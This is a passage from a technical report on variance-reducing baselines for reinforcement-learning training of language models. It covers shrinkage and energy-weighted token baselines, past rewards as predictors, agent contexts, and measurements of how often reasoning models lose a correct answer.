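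To see what this does to the advantages, one can use a decomposition from Zeng and colleagues: the mean squared advantage is the variance of the reward plus the squared error of the baseline as an estimate of the prompt's average. In the example above, the tokens after the deciding step have these mean squared advantages:

| Baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out mean, 4 rollouts | 0.33 |
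| Leave-one-out mean, 8 rollouts | 0.29 |
| Leave-one-out mean, 16 rollouts | 0.27 |
| Exact prompt mean | 0.25 |
| Exact prefix value | 0.09 |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 lowers the figure by about 7%, and no number of rollouts takes it below 0.25. Larger groups also reduce noise by averaging the gradients of more rollouts, whatever the baseline, but a method with a critic gains just as much from this averaging.

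Zeng and colleagues improve the prompt mean without sampling more. They draw on Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s about estimating several averages at once. When there are at least three, pulling each estimate towards a common value can reduce the total error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another. Their shrinkage baseline pulls each prompt's leave-one-out mean $\hat\mu_i$ towards the average reward $\bar\mu$ of the other prompts in the batch:

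$$b_i = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_i + \lambda\,\bar\mu, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $v$ is the average sampling variance of a leave-one-out mean, and $s$ is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. The baseline gives more weight to the batch mean when $v$ is large, which happens with few rollouts per prompt, and more to the prompt's own leave-one-out mean when $s$ is large, which happens when prompts differ widely in difficulty. Since $\lambda$ is also computed from the other prompts' rewards, the baseline is admissible.

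Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with 4 rollouts each, an average reward variance of 0.15 within a prompt, and a variance of 0.10 in success rate across prompts. Then $v = 0.15/3 = 0.05$ and $\lambda$ is about 0.33. The baseline's squared error falls from 0.05 to about 0.033, which lowers the mean squared advantage from 0.20 to 0.183, a reduction of 8%. Knowing every success rate exactly would lower the mean squared advantage to 0.15.

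In four training experiments, Zeng and colleagues measured gradient variance 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with the shrinkage baseline than with the leave-one-out mean. A better prompt mean cannot explain the largest reduction on its own. As long as score sizes and advantages are unrelated, replacing the leave-one-out mean of $G$ rollouts with the exact success rate removes at most $1/G$ of the mean squared advantage, which is 25% for four rollouts and 50% for two. However, the researchers measured each baseline in a separate training run, and two runs that start alike soon have different policies with different gradients. They also compared the baselines on saved checkpoints, which is fairer because the policy is fixed. They estimated the true success rates and gradients by extensive sampling, and the shrinkage baseline came closer to both than the leave-one-out mean did.

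### Weighting returns by the size of the gradient

Predicting the return as well as possible is not quite the same as minimising gradient noise, because an error in the baseline does more damage when it multiplies a large score. The quantity to minimise is $\mathbb{E}[(R - b)^2\,\lVert\psi\rVert^2]$, where $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the score vector. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

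$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards in which samples with larger scores count for more.

In the two-token example from the first section, the average reward and $b^*$ differ once the probabilities are unequal. Token A has a reward of 11 and a probability of 0.9, and token B has a reward of 10 and a probability of 0.1. Their scores are +0.1 and -0.9, and the true gradient is 0.09. The average reward is 10.9, but $b^*$ is only 10.1 because B's squared score is 81 times as large as A's.

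| Baseline | Gradient sample for A | Gradient sample for B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | -9.00 | 3.03 |
| 10.9 (average reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 10.1 (gradient-weighted) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Using the average reward as the baseline removes more than 99% of the variance, but the remaining standard deviation is still 2.7 times the gradient. Dayan found the optimal baseline for two actions in 1990. It weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action, which here gives $0.1 \times 11 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.1$. Weaver and Tao (2013) derived the squared-score weighting for sequences of actions in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2001. Greensmith and colleagues showed that any other baseline adds variance equal to its squared distance from the optimum, weighted by the squared scores. In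 the example, the average reward is 0.8 from the optimum, so it adds a variance of $0.8^2 \times 0.09 = 0.0576$, or a standard deviation of 0.24.

Weaver and Tao also proved that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count, approaches 1. In their test on a three-state system, the best baseline moved from about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. The result does not carry over to a response with one final reward, because they studied an endless stream of rewards in which the influence of each action fades, so that most later rewards are unrelated to the size of that action's score.

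*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) gives the weighted formula for whole responses from a language model. The version for a single prefix takes both averages over the continuations of that prefix. The resulting baseline equals the prefix value if the score has the same length whichever token the model draws. But unlikely tokens have longer scores, so the optimal baseline gives more weight to the returns that follow them. The practical obstacle is the extra computation, because measuring each token's score requires a separate backward pass through the network.

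### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li and colleagues designed the Optimal Token Baseline to make gradient weighting affordable. They define the realized energy of a rollout at token $t$ as the sum of its squared score lengths so far, $W_t = \sum_{j \le t} \lVert\psi_j\rVert^2$. The baseline at position $t$ is the average return of the group, weighted by this energy:

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i G_t^{(i)}\, W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

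To avoid the backward passes, they measure the score with respect to the logits, the numbers that the network outputs just before it converts them into probabilities. This score is a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the probability vector $\pi$. Its squared length needs only the probabilities that the network has already computed:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2.$$

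When only two tokens have nonzero probability, drawing one adds 0.0002 to the rollout's energy if its probability was 0.99, 0.5 if it was 0.5, and 1.96 if it was 0.01. A rollout's energy therefore comes mainly from positions where the model was unsure or drew an unlikely token.

The proxy is well justified for the last layer, because the length of that layer's gradient is the length of the logit score times the length of the layer's input, and a normalisation step keeps the input's length nearly constant. For the earlier layers, Li and colleagues assume that the gradient passes back evenly, so that the same proportion holds.

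The derivation needs further assumptions because the noise of the whole gradient also depends on how scores at different positions align. Solving for the baseline exactly would require storing a vector with billions of entries for every token, so Li and colleagues assume that scores within a response tend to point in similar directions and that their advantages tend to share a sign. This lets them replace all the cross terms with the total energy of the response. At token $t$ the future part of that energy is still unknown, so they assume it is about the same for all rollouts of a prompt. The result is a mixture of the energy-weighted average above and the plain group mean, of which they keep only the energy-weighted part. The baseline they call "optimal" is therefore the solution of a simplified problem.

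Given the prefix, the next token's score averages to zero, so its product with any earlier score does too. Scores therefore cannot point in similar directions on average over the policy's own samples, which conflicts with the derivation's assumption that they do. The derivation could still hold if the products are positive after weighting by advantages, but that would have to be tested. As evidence, Li and colleagues report that a variant using only the current token's energy trained less well. A simpler possible explanation is that one token's energy can differ by a factor of thousands between rollouts, so a single rollout may often determine most of the variant's baseline, whereas a running sum is much steadier.

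This baseline changes from token to token, but it depends only on the prompt and the position, not on the contents of the prefix. Two rollouts at token 2,000 receive the same baseline even if one has a correct derivation and the other contains an error. In the worked case, suppose the rollouts with a value of 0.1 have twice the energy of those with a value of 0.9. The baseline is then about 0.37 for all of them, and the energy-weighted mean squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.23. Using exact prefix values as the baseline would reduce it to 0.09.

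The average also includes only rollouts that still have a token at that position. Once all the other rollouts in the group have ended, the baseline equals the remaining rollout's own reward, so its advantage is zero. In small groups, this means the end of the longest response gets no update. The advantage is also zero in a group of one, so verl's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* (2026), the documentation of a training library that includes the method, calls for more than one rollout per prompt.

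Li and colleagues report strong results. They trained models on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, either in a single turn or over several turns with access to a Python interpreter. They compared peak scores, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, on benchmarks including the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Method | AIME 2024, single turn (8B model) | AIME 2024, with Python (7B model) |
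|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.35 | 27.60 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 28.96 | 25.00 |
| Energy-weighted, one value per response | 33.13 | 30.63 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.29 | 41.46 |

With 4 rollouts per prompt, the Optimal Token Baseline performed about as well as with 32, using 66% fewer tokens in the single-turn setting and 68% fewer with Python. In the Python setting, most competing methods collapsed within about 100 steps, with the gradient suddenly growing and scores falling. Using response length instead of the energy proxy, as the earlier method OPO does, also led to early collapse. In the paper's data, responses of equal length had very different energies, and longer responses within a group tended to have less energy.

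Much of the advantage in the table therefore comes from runs that kept going while others failed. Lower variance is a plausible reason, but the baseline may also have helped by changing the expected update. It does this when the sampler's probabilities differ from the trained policy's, and here they differed slightly. Correcting for this mismatch alone made GRPO steadier in the single-turn setting but not with Python, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole cause.

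### Whether less noise means better learning

Standard optimisation theory gives a reason to expect that it does. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from this bound on the improvement from one step of size $\alpha$ with a noisy gradient $\hat g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{\text{new}})] - J(\theta) \;\ge\; \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat g),$$

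where $L$ limits how sharply the objective curves. Noise reduces the guaranteed progress, but its cost shrinks with the square of the step size, so it matters less when steps are small.

Chung and colleagues then show that baselines with the same variance can lead to different training outcomes. The variance is a parabola in the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimises it give equal variance. They compared such a pair on a problem with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favoured the worst. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. With the lower one, the policy settled quickly, in some runs on the action worth 0.7.

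The baseline affects exploration through the sign of the advantage. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions it has just sampled. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which pushes the policy away from its recent choices and keeps it exploring. They proved that on one three-action problem, the minimum-variance baseline can make the policy converge to a worse action, while a noisier baseline always leads it to the best one.

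*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) identifies a case where variance reduction cannot explain why a baseline helps. With the method it studies, the variance of the gradient estimate has no upper limit, with or without a baseline. Without one, the policy can get stuck on a bad action forever, but with the policy's expected reward as the baseline, it reaches the best action with probability 1. As an action comes to dominate, the expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so its advantage shrinks towards zero and the policy stops reinforcing it. Other actions then keep enough probability for the policy to try them again.

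Both papers prove that training can fail with the natural policy gradient, which in these problems divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so sampling a rare action causes a very large step. Their proofs use a few actions and one sample per update. Language models usually train with ordinary gradients averaged over a hundred or more rollouts, and Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges in their two-action problem. The guarantee in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* also needs a step size based on the true rewards, which no one knows in practice. These papers are therefore weak evidence that a minimum-variance baseline would cause a language model's training to get stuck.

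Whether a baseline is too low or too high affects training more generally, including with prefix-based baselines. A checkpoint reward from early in the reasoning will often be too low, because the model cannot answer yet. If it is 0 and rewards are 0 or 1, no advantage is negative. Failed rollouts then have no effect, and successful ones make all their later tokens more likely, whether or not those tokens were useful. A baseline that is too high by the same amount has the same squared error, but it pushes probability away from the tokens the policy sampled.

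Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that noise was a serious problem for a pretrained model. They also found that PPO's clipping, which is meant to prevent overly large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time, and that training went slightly better without it. This is good evidence that destructive updates were rare in the summarisation and dialogue tasks they studied. But Li and colleagues recorded training collapses on long mathematical reasoning, which suggests that the conclusion does not extend to responses of thousands of tokens with a single reward at the end.

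The cleanest tests change the baseline and keep the expected gradient the same. Zeng and colleagues replaced the leave-one-out mean with the shrinkage baseline, which raised accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. A smaller comparison trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using five random seeds. Shrinkage beat the best of five other baselines by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points with 2, 4 and 8 rollouts per prompt, respectively. These gains are modest, as expected from a baseline that still ignores the prefix.

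Venkatraman and colleagues compared two critics with the same training and compute, one of which also received extra information such as the reference answer. Both gave unbiased gradients. In all four settings, the critic with extra information explained more of the variance and led to higher rewards. Both the difference in explained variance and the gain in reward were largest on Sudoku puzzles and smallest on a mixture of reasoning tasks with groups of eight. These results support the view that less noise improves learning, but they cannot establish a precise relationship because they cover only four settings with two or three seeds each, all on 4-billion-parameter models.

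Poor predictions early in training may do lasting damage to the policy. On Sudoku, training with the ordinary critic produced a worse policy than training with the group mean, even though the mixture of the two baselines eventually gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's bad early predictions slowed the policy's learning and that the delay compounded.

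Venkatraman and colleagues also found a case where accepting some bias helped. When the PPO setting $\lambda$ is 1, the critic's predictions replace none of the observed return. The next value Ahmadian and colleagues tried was 0.95, which reduces the weight of the final reward by 5% for each token back from the end, so a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of it. Venkatraman and colleagues tried 0.999888, which preserves 40% of the final reward over 8,192 tokens, and both of their critics then trained clearly better policies than at 1.

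## What past rewards mean in classical reinforcement learning and in text generation

Many prefix-based baselines use a reward that the training program has already measured. The main example is the checkpoint reward, the score of the answer a model gives when the program cuts its reasoning short. A baseline predicts the return, and a past reward may be a good predictor of it. This doesn't conflict with the standard advice in reinforcement learning to ignore past rewards when updating the policy, because that advice is about which rewards count towards the return. "Don't Let the Past Distract You", in OpenAI's *Extra Material* for an introductory course, gives the proof behind the advice.

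### Dropping past rewards from the return

Suppose that a reward $r_k$ can arrive after any token $k$. The usual justification for leaving earlier rewards out of the return-to-go is causality, since a token cannot influence them. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, points out that this slogan does not show where the earlier rewards disappear from the algebra. In his derivation they never appear. The reward $r_k$ depends only on the text up to token $k$, so its gradient contains only the scores of those tokens:

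$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[r_k \sum_{t \le k} \psi_t\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\psi_t \sum_{k \ge t} r_k\Big].$$

The second step only changes the order of summation, and the inner sum on the right is the return-to-go. We can also get the return-to-go by starting from the sum of all rewards and removing the past ones. The prefix determines the past rewards, so the product of a past reward and the current score averages to zero, by the same proof that shows a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased.

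The total of past rewards, $P_t = \sum_{k<t} r_k$, is therefore an admissible baseline, and subtracting it from the total return gives the return-to-go. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* uses the same fact to show that a single reward for the whole response is enough for an unbiased gradient. If that reward is the sum of unknown rewards for the response's tokens, the gradient at each token needs only the rewards from that token onward, and adding the earlier ones does not change the gradient's expected value.

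Subtracting any multiple of $P_t$ from $G_t$ leaves the gradient unbiased, so we can choose the multiplier $c$ in $G_t - cP_t$ to reduce noise. Setting $c = -1$ gives the total return, and $c = 0$ gives the return-to-go. A positive $c$ uses past rewards as a forecast of later ones and subtracts the forecast. By the correlation formula, the best $c$ has the same sign as the correlation between $P_t$ and $G_t$, so it is positive if high rewards so far tend to precede high rewards later and negative if they tend to precede low ones.

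### Increments and levels

Some rewards are increments, which the agent collects once. For example, a coin in a grid gives a reward when the agent picks it up and is then gone. Other rewards are levels, which are repeated measurements of the same quantity, such as whether the model's answer is right so far.

Suppose a grid holds ten coins and the agent always collects all of them before time runs out. Halfway through, it has collected either 3 or 7 with equal probability, so 7 or 3 remain. In a second example, a language model's answer at a checkpoint is right half of the time. A right answer stays right until the end in 90% of cases, and a wrong one becomes right in 10%. Only the final reward counts towards the return-to-go. For each example, the table gives the variance that remains after the checkpoint when a constant baseline subtracts the average.

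| Quantity that multiplies the score | Coins | Answer right so far |
|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go plus past reward ($c = -1$) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Return-to-go ($c = 0$) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Return-to-go minus past reward ($c = 1$) | 16 | 0.10 |
| Best multiplier | $c = -1$, leaves 0 | $c = 0.8$, leaves 0.09 |

Subtracting the past reward removes 60% of the variance for the answers and quadruples it for the coins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents dropping past rewards as a way to reduce variance. This is normally right, but the coins are an exception because the total return varies less than the return-to-go when past and future rewards offset each other strongly enough.

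Past and future reward increments can be positively or negatively correlated depending on the environment, so a past increment is not a dependable predictor without knowledge of the task. If coins lie in clusters, an agent that has just found several may be about to find more. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a large class of tasks with diminishing returns, where a new item adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it. In such tasks, an agent that has already gained a lot often has less left to gain.

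A level is a more natural predictor because the later measurement covers much of what the earlier one covered. A correct derivation that earned a reward at token 2,000 is still in the text at token 4,000. The two measurements are also on the same scale, so one can subtract the earlier from the later without learning a conversion. How closely they agree depends on whether rewards tend to rise as the text grows, which the next section examines.

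### When past rewards add nothing

A state is Markov if, once one knows it, the earlier history gives no further information about the future. The expected return is then the same whatever rewards came before:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, P_t] = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t] = V(s_t).$$

If the baseline is the exact value $V(s_t)$, its error $G_t - V(s_t)$ is uncorrelated with past rewards. The best multiplier for $P_t$ is then zero, and any other multiplier $c$ adds $c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P_t)$ to the variance. Past rewards are therefore of little use in classical baselines. In the coin grid, a state that records which coins remain already determines the value, so the number collected is redundant. If the agent sees only its own position, the number collected helps predict the value because it indicates how many coins are left.

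For a language model, the prefix is Markov by construction. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that researchers use the whole text as the state because the next token generally depends on all previous ones. The argument above therefore applies to text generation too. If the training program had the exact prefix value, a checkpoint reward would only add noise.

The prefix determines how likely the policy is to finish correctly, but in practice the critic does not know this probability. To estimate it for a mathematics problem, an ordinary critic must judge whether the reasoning so far is leading to the right answer, without access to the solution. The checkpoint reward comes from a grader that has the solution, so it gives the baseline information that is hard for a critic to extract from the text.

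The difficulty of estimating the value also explains why levels get less attention in classical control. A task that gives a reward at every step for keeping a pendulum upright rewards a level, and the last reward predicts the next fairly well. But a small critic can quickly learn the value from just two numbers, the pendulum's angle and speed, so an earlier reward adds little information.

### What text generation supplies

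Prefix-based baselines are practical in text generation because the state contains the whole history, appending a token is deterministic, and the program can restart generation from any prefix by feeding the text back to the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) builds on such restarts and notes that typical reinforcement learning environments rarely allow them. Gym, a standard collection of environments, only allows resets to the initial state.

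The fourth property is that a partial text can yield an answer with little computation. Qi and colleagues insert a marker that ends the reasoning and then prompt the model to state its answer. In their experiments, the reasoning could run to 8,000 tokens and each answer to 128. Their method, which included sampling four answers at each of four checkpoints, added less than 10% to the training time of GRPO. A grader must also be able to score these early answers, which is straightforward when the answer is a number and much harder when it is an essay.

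| Property | Critic | Sampled continuations | Checkpoint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State holds the whole history | Lets the critic see everything that affects the outcome | Lets a continuation start where the rollout was | Keeps earlier progress available to later tokens |
| Appending is deterministic | Leaves less luck to predict | Leaves less luck to average out | Prevents outside events from undoing progress |
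| Restart from a prefix | Not needed | Needed at every prefix to be valued | Needed at each checkpoint, to branch off an answer |
| Cheap answer from a partial text | Not needed | Not needed, since each continuation runs to the end | Needed |

These properties determine how accurate the baseline is and how much computation it needs, but the gradient is unbiased without them as long as the current token cannot influence the baseline. For example, because appending a token is deterministic, the change in prefix value equals the token's true advantage. In an environment with random transitions, that change would also include the randomness of the transition.

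### How unusual the prefix property is

In text generation, the current text is always a prefix of any future text. Any task has this property if one defines the state as the full history, because the history at one step is the beginning of the history at the next. Qi and colleagues' claim that this is a "unique property" separating language models from traditional reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. Siboni derives the return-to-go from prefixes of trajectories in a general task that need not involve language, and *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can treat a group of past states as a single, larger Markov state.

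The property alone also does not make earlier rewards predictive. In the coin grid, the history at the halfway point is a prefix of the complete history, but a high reward by then means a low one afterwards. The correlation requires a reward that measures a level. Qi and colleagues also make an assumption about how that level changes as the text grows.

Levels also have a precedent. Qi and colleagues cite a 2012 system by Karayev and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to choose which object detector to run next on an image. Its objective is the area under the curve of accuracy against time, so early accuracy counts at every later moment. Predictable transitions also occur outside language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, list seven classical kinds of task, from Atari games to robot locomotion. Of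 these, only board games have known transitions, as language models do. A chess or Go program can also copy a position and play on from it any number of times.

Language models are distinctive in combining three properties: the state contains the whole history, it is easy to copy, and a short extra generation turns it into something a grader can score. A critic, the obvious alternative, is also unusually resource-intensive for them. In ReMax, Li and colleagues made a related argument from three differences between language models and a game such as StarCraft II: generation is fast, transitions are deterministic, and the reward arrives once per response. They used these differences to justify removing the critic, not to build a baseline from the prefix. Qi and colleagues are therefore right that the common methods do not take advantage of what the prefix offers.

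*RL in Name Only?* (2025) raises a different objection to the usual formulation. It argues that if the state is just the model's own past actions and the only reward comes at the end, the task reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with a single choice, which here is the whole response. The prefix can still be useful for a baseline in this case. The previous section's worked example also had only a final reward, and an exact prefix value still removed most of the noise after the deciding step.

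### Tools that change an outside world

An agent is a language model that works over many turns, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reading what they return. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews methods for working out which actions earned a reward, and warns that using text does not guarantee the properties above. The same tool call can succeed once and time out the next time. A web page can change between visits, and an agent that queries a database sees only the query results.

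The text is then no longer a complete state, and this affects each baseline differently. A critic has to predict an outcome that depends partly on information missing from its input. Sampling continuations requires a copy of the environment as well as the text, since feeding back a transcript does not restore a deleted file. A checkpoint reward can become outdated. Suppose a coding agent's program passes all its tests at the checkpoint and the agent then overwrites a file the program needs. The text still records that the tests passed, but the program no longer works. Scoring an unfinished task may also require a separate copy of the environment, so that the test does not interfere with the agent's work.

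Hidden state can also make past rewards more useful. The Markov argument fails when the text omits something relevant, so a baseline that includes an earlier reward may predict better than even the best baseline that uses only the text. For example, if a hidden test suite passed ten turns ago, that result gives evidence about files that the agent never printed.

Zhang proves that we cannot always tell from text records even whether an action helped or harmed. In his construction, a hidden coin flip sets the action and the reward is always 1. The records are consistent both with the action raising the expected reward by 0.5 and with the action lowering it by 0.5. This is a serious problem for anyone assigning credit from logs in which actions depended on hidden information. It does not bias the baselines in this report, because when a policy reads only its context, nothing hidden can influence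 its choice once that context is fixed.

### Contexts that an agent summarizes or cuts

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can read at once. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two ways of handling this in software agents, hiding tool outputs that fall outside a rolling window and having a language model summarize earlier turns. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summarizing part of training. When the history approaches the limit, the policy writes a summary and continues from that and the most recent turns. The summary's tokens are also actions, and the final reward is used to train them along with the rest.

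A checkpoint reward from before the cut is still admissible as a baseline for the summary and all later tokens, because those tokens cannot change it. A reward measured after the cut is inadmissible for the summary's tokens, because the answer depends on what the summary preserved. The larger problem is that the earlier reward may no longer predict success. If the summary omits a correct result from the reasoning, a checkpoint reward of 1 was measured on text that the model can no longer read. If the omission lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%, a baseline of 1 differs from the expected reward by 0.5, as does a baseline of 0.

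*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) cautions that a shortened context is not necessarily a Markov state. For instance, a file edited early may affect the final tests even if the summary omits the edit.

Some contexts lose text even when they aren't deliberately summarized. Chat templates turn a list of messages into a single prompt, and LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes how the default templates of models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent software delivers terminal output as a user message, so each command can erase the reasoning that led to it. *Sequence Extension*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' training service, uses the term "extension property" for the condition that each turn only appends to the existing context. When this property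 holds, the trainer can process a conversation as one sequence, and compute grows linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically, as it does when every turn breaks the property. Prime Intellect handles a break by starting a new training sample, so that each token keeps the context in which the model generated it.

Changing the context can bias the gradient as well as add computation. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo". If the software stores the word as text and converts it back, the tokenizer produces the single token "Hello", which the model never sampled. The trainer then computes scores for a different sequence or in a different context, so even a baseline computed before the token can shift the expected gradient. The same can happen when the sampler and the trained policy differ. Storing the original tokens and only appending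 to them prevents the retokenization error.

### Re-fed text and the original decoder state

Even identical tokens may not restore the model exactly. While generating, a model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache. Feeding the same text back recomputes these results in a different order, and because computers round after each operation, the results differ slightly. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how this affects estimates of a single token's contribution to success. He took tokens where the model had been nearly undecided, sampled continuations with the original token and with the runner-up, and compared their success rates on school mathematics problems. He did this twice from the stored cache and once from re-fed text.

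The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model with four continuations per alternative. Among estimates that were not zero throughout, re-feeding changed the sign of 33.8%, counting changes to or from zero, while repeating the run from the stored cache changed 15.1%. Reversals between helpful and harmful were much rarer, at 3.9% with re-feeding and 1.1% with the stored cache. Every difference disappeared when Matteson switched to software that always does its arithmetic in the same order.

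This is a minor problem for a baseline. The average shift in the estimates was -0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a baseline computed before the token stays admissible even if it is slightly wrong. The effect matters more for methods that identify individual tokens as decisive. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the selections from re-fed text and from the stored cache shared 68% of their combined tokens, compared with 84% for two runs from the cache.

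## When an earlier reward predicts a later one

Qi and colleagues justify subtracting a checkpoint reward with a short argument about reasoning models:

1. The text written so far is part of every continuation.
2. An ideal answerer extracts the best answer from whatever text it has.
3. The reward therefore never falls as the text grows.
4. Current and future rewards are therefore correlated.
5. The current reward is therefore a suitable baseline.

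The opening premise is true as long as the model only appends to its context. The ideal answerer is an assumption, because in training the language model itself must state the answer at each checkpoint. Even with an ideal answerer, each of the three inferences needs a further condition.

### What an ideal answerer can guarantee

More text cannot hurt an ideal answerer on average, because it can always ignore the addition. Write $P(a \mid s)$ for the probability, given the text $s$, that answer $a$ is correct. The ideal answerer names the answer with the highest probability. If it had to keep that answer after reading a longer text $s'$, its expected success would stay the same, so being free to choose again can only help:

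$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a P(a \mid s') \,\big|\, s\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[P(a \mid s') \,\big|\, s\big] = \max_a P(a \mid s).$$

Reward can still fall on single rollouts. Suppose the text so far makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely, and the next page of reasoning is a check that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Before the check, the ideal answerer names A and is right 60% of the time. Afterward, its best policy is to follow the check, so it is right 80% of the time. But in 12% of cases A was right and the check pointed to B, so it gives up a correct answer. In another 32% it corrects a wrong one.

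The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In this example, success falls from 100% to 80% when the answer is A and rises from 0% to 80% when it is B. Qi and colleagues state their inequality for each question separately, which extra information cannot guarantee.

They then also assume that the reward never falls on any rollout. This requires the answerer to recognise the right answer once it has appeared and keep it. The same issue arises with anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment and usually give better results the longer they run. Such an algorithm can ensure that quality never falls by keeping the best result so far, but only if it can tell which result is best. Qi and colleagues model their training objective on these algorithms, and *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control systems built from them.

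A model solving a mathematics problem has no answer key, so Qi and colleagues rely on the gap between generating and verifying. Because checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the model can search until a candidate passes its own check. The more reliable the check, the closer the reward comes to never falling.

### How often models lose a correct answer

The most relevant measurement comes from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), because its main model is the 1.5-billion-parameter one that Qi and colleagues trained. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran the model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At checkpoints every 512 tokens, they branched off from the rollout and made the model answer. In 379 rollouts, the model gave a correct answer at a checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four new continuations from the first such checkpoint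 in each rollout. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%), and at 348 of the 379 checkpoints all four ended with the correct answer.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. Twelve of the 379 original rollouts had ended wrong, and new continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. On most problems, then, the reward almost never falls once it has reached 1, but on a few the early answer poorly predicts the final one. If a policy is right half of the time at the checkpoint and half at the end, and loses half of its early correct answers, the two rewards are uncorrelated. Subtracting the early reward instead of the group mean then doubles the mean squared advantage, from 0.25 to 0.50.

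Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of task in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They replayed recorded reasoning from five models and compared the answers that different early-stopping methods would have produced. When one method stopped at a correct answer, methods that stopped later on the same text sometimes got it wrong. This happened least often for one model on the 2026 AIME (0.83%) and most often for another on HaluEval, a test of factual errors (20.59%).

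Some of these reversals could be luck, since the models sample their answers. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues picked random stopping points, sampled eight answers at each, and fitted the never-falling sequence of success probabilities that best matched the results. The observed drops from earlier to later points were larger than this fit allows, by 1.17 percentage points on average and 3.55 in the worst setting. So the success probability sometimes falls during a single rollout, though usually only slightly.

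*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, obtained by forcing an answer at every line break. Qwen3 reached a correct answer at some point on 91.7% of 2025 AIME problems but ended with one on only 58.3%, so it lost 36% of the correct answers it had found.

| Source | What counts as a loss | Task | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A new continuation from the first correct checkpoint ends wrong | MATH-500 | 3.6% |
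| Nguyen and colleagues | A later stopping point gives a wrong answer | MATH-500 | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8.3% to 17.9% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Correct at any line break, wrong at the end | GPQA (science) | 24% to 28% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | The same | AIME 2025 | 36% to 46% |

The ranges cover different models, and part of the gap between the studies comes from how often they probe for an answer. Qwen3's AIME solutions averaged 372 steps, and a correct answer at any one step was enough to count. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that forced answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions change briefly and then revert about three times per solution, and frequent probing picks up these changes. On GPQA, where each question has four options, a model that made a new random guess at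 each of ten points would be right at least once 94% of the time.

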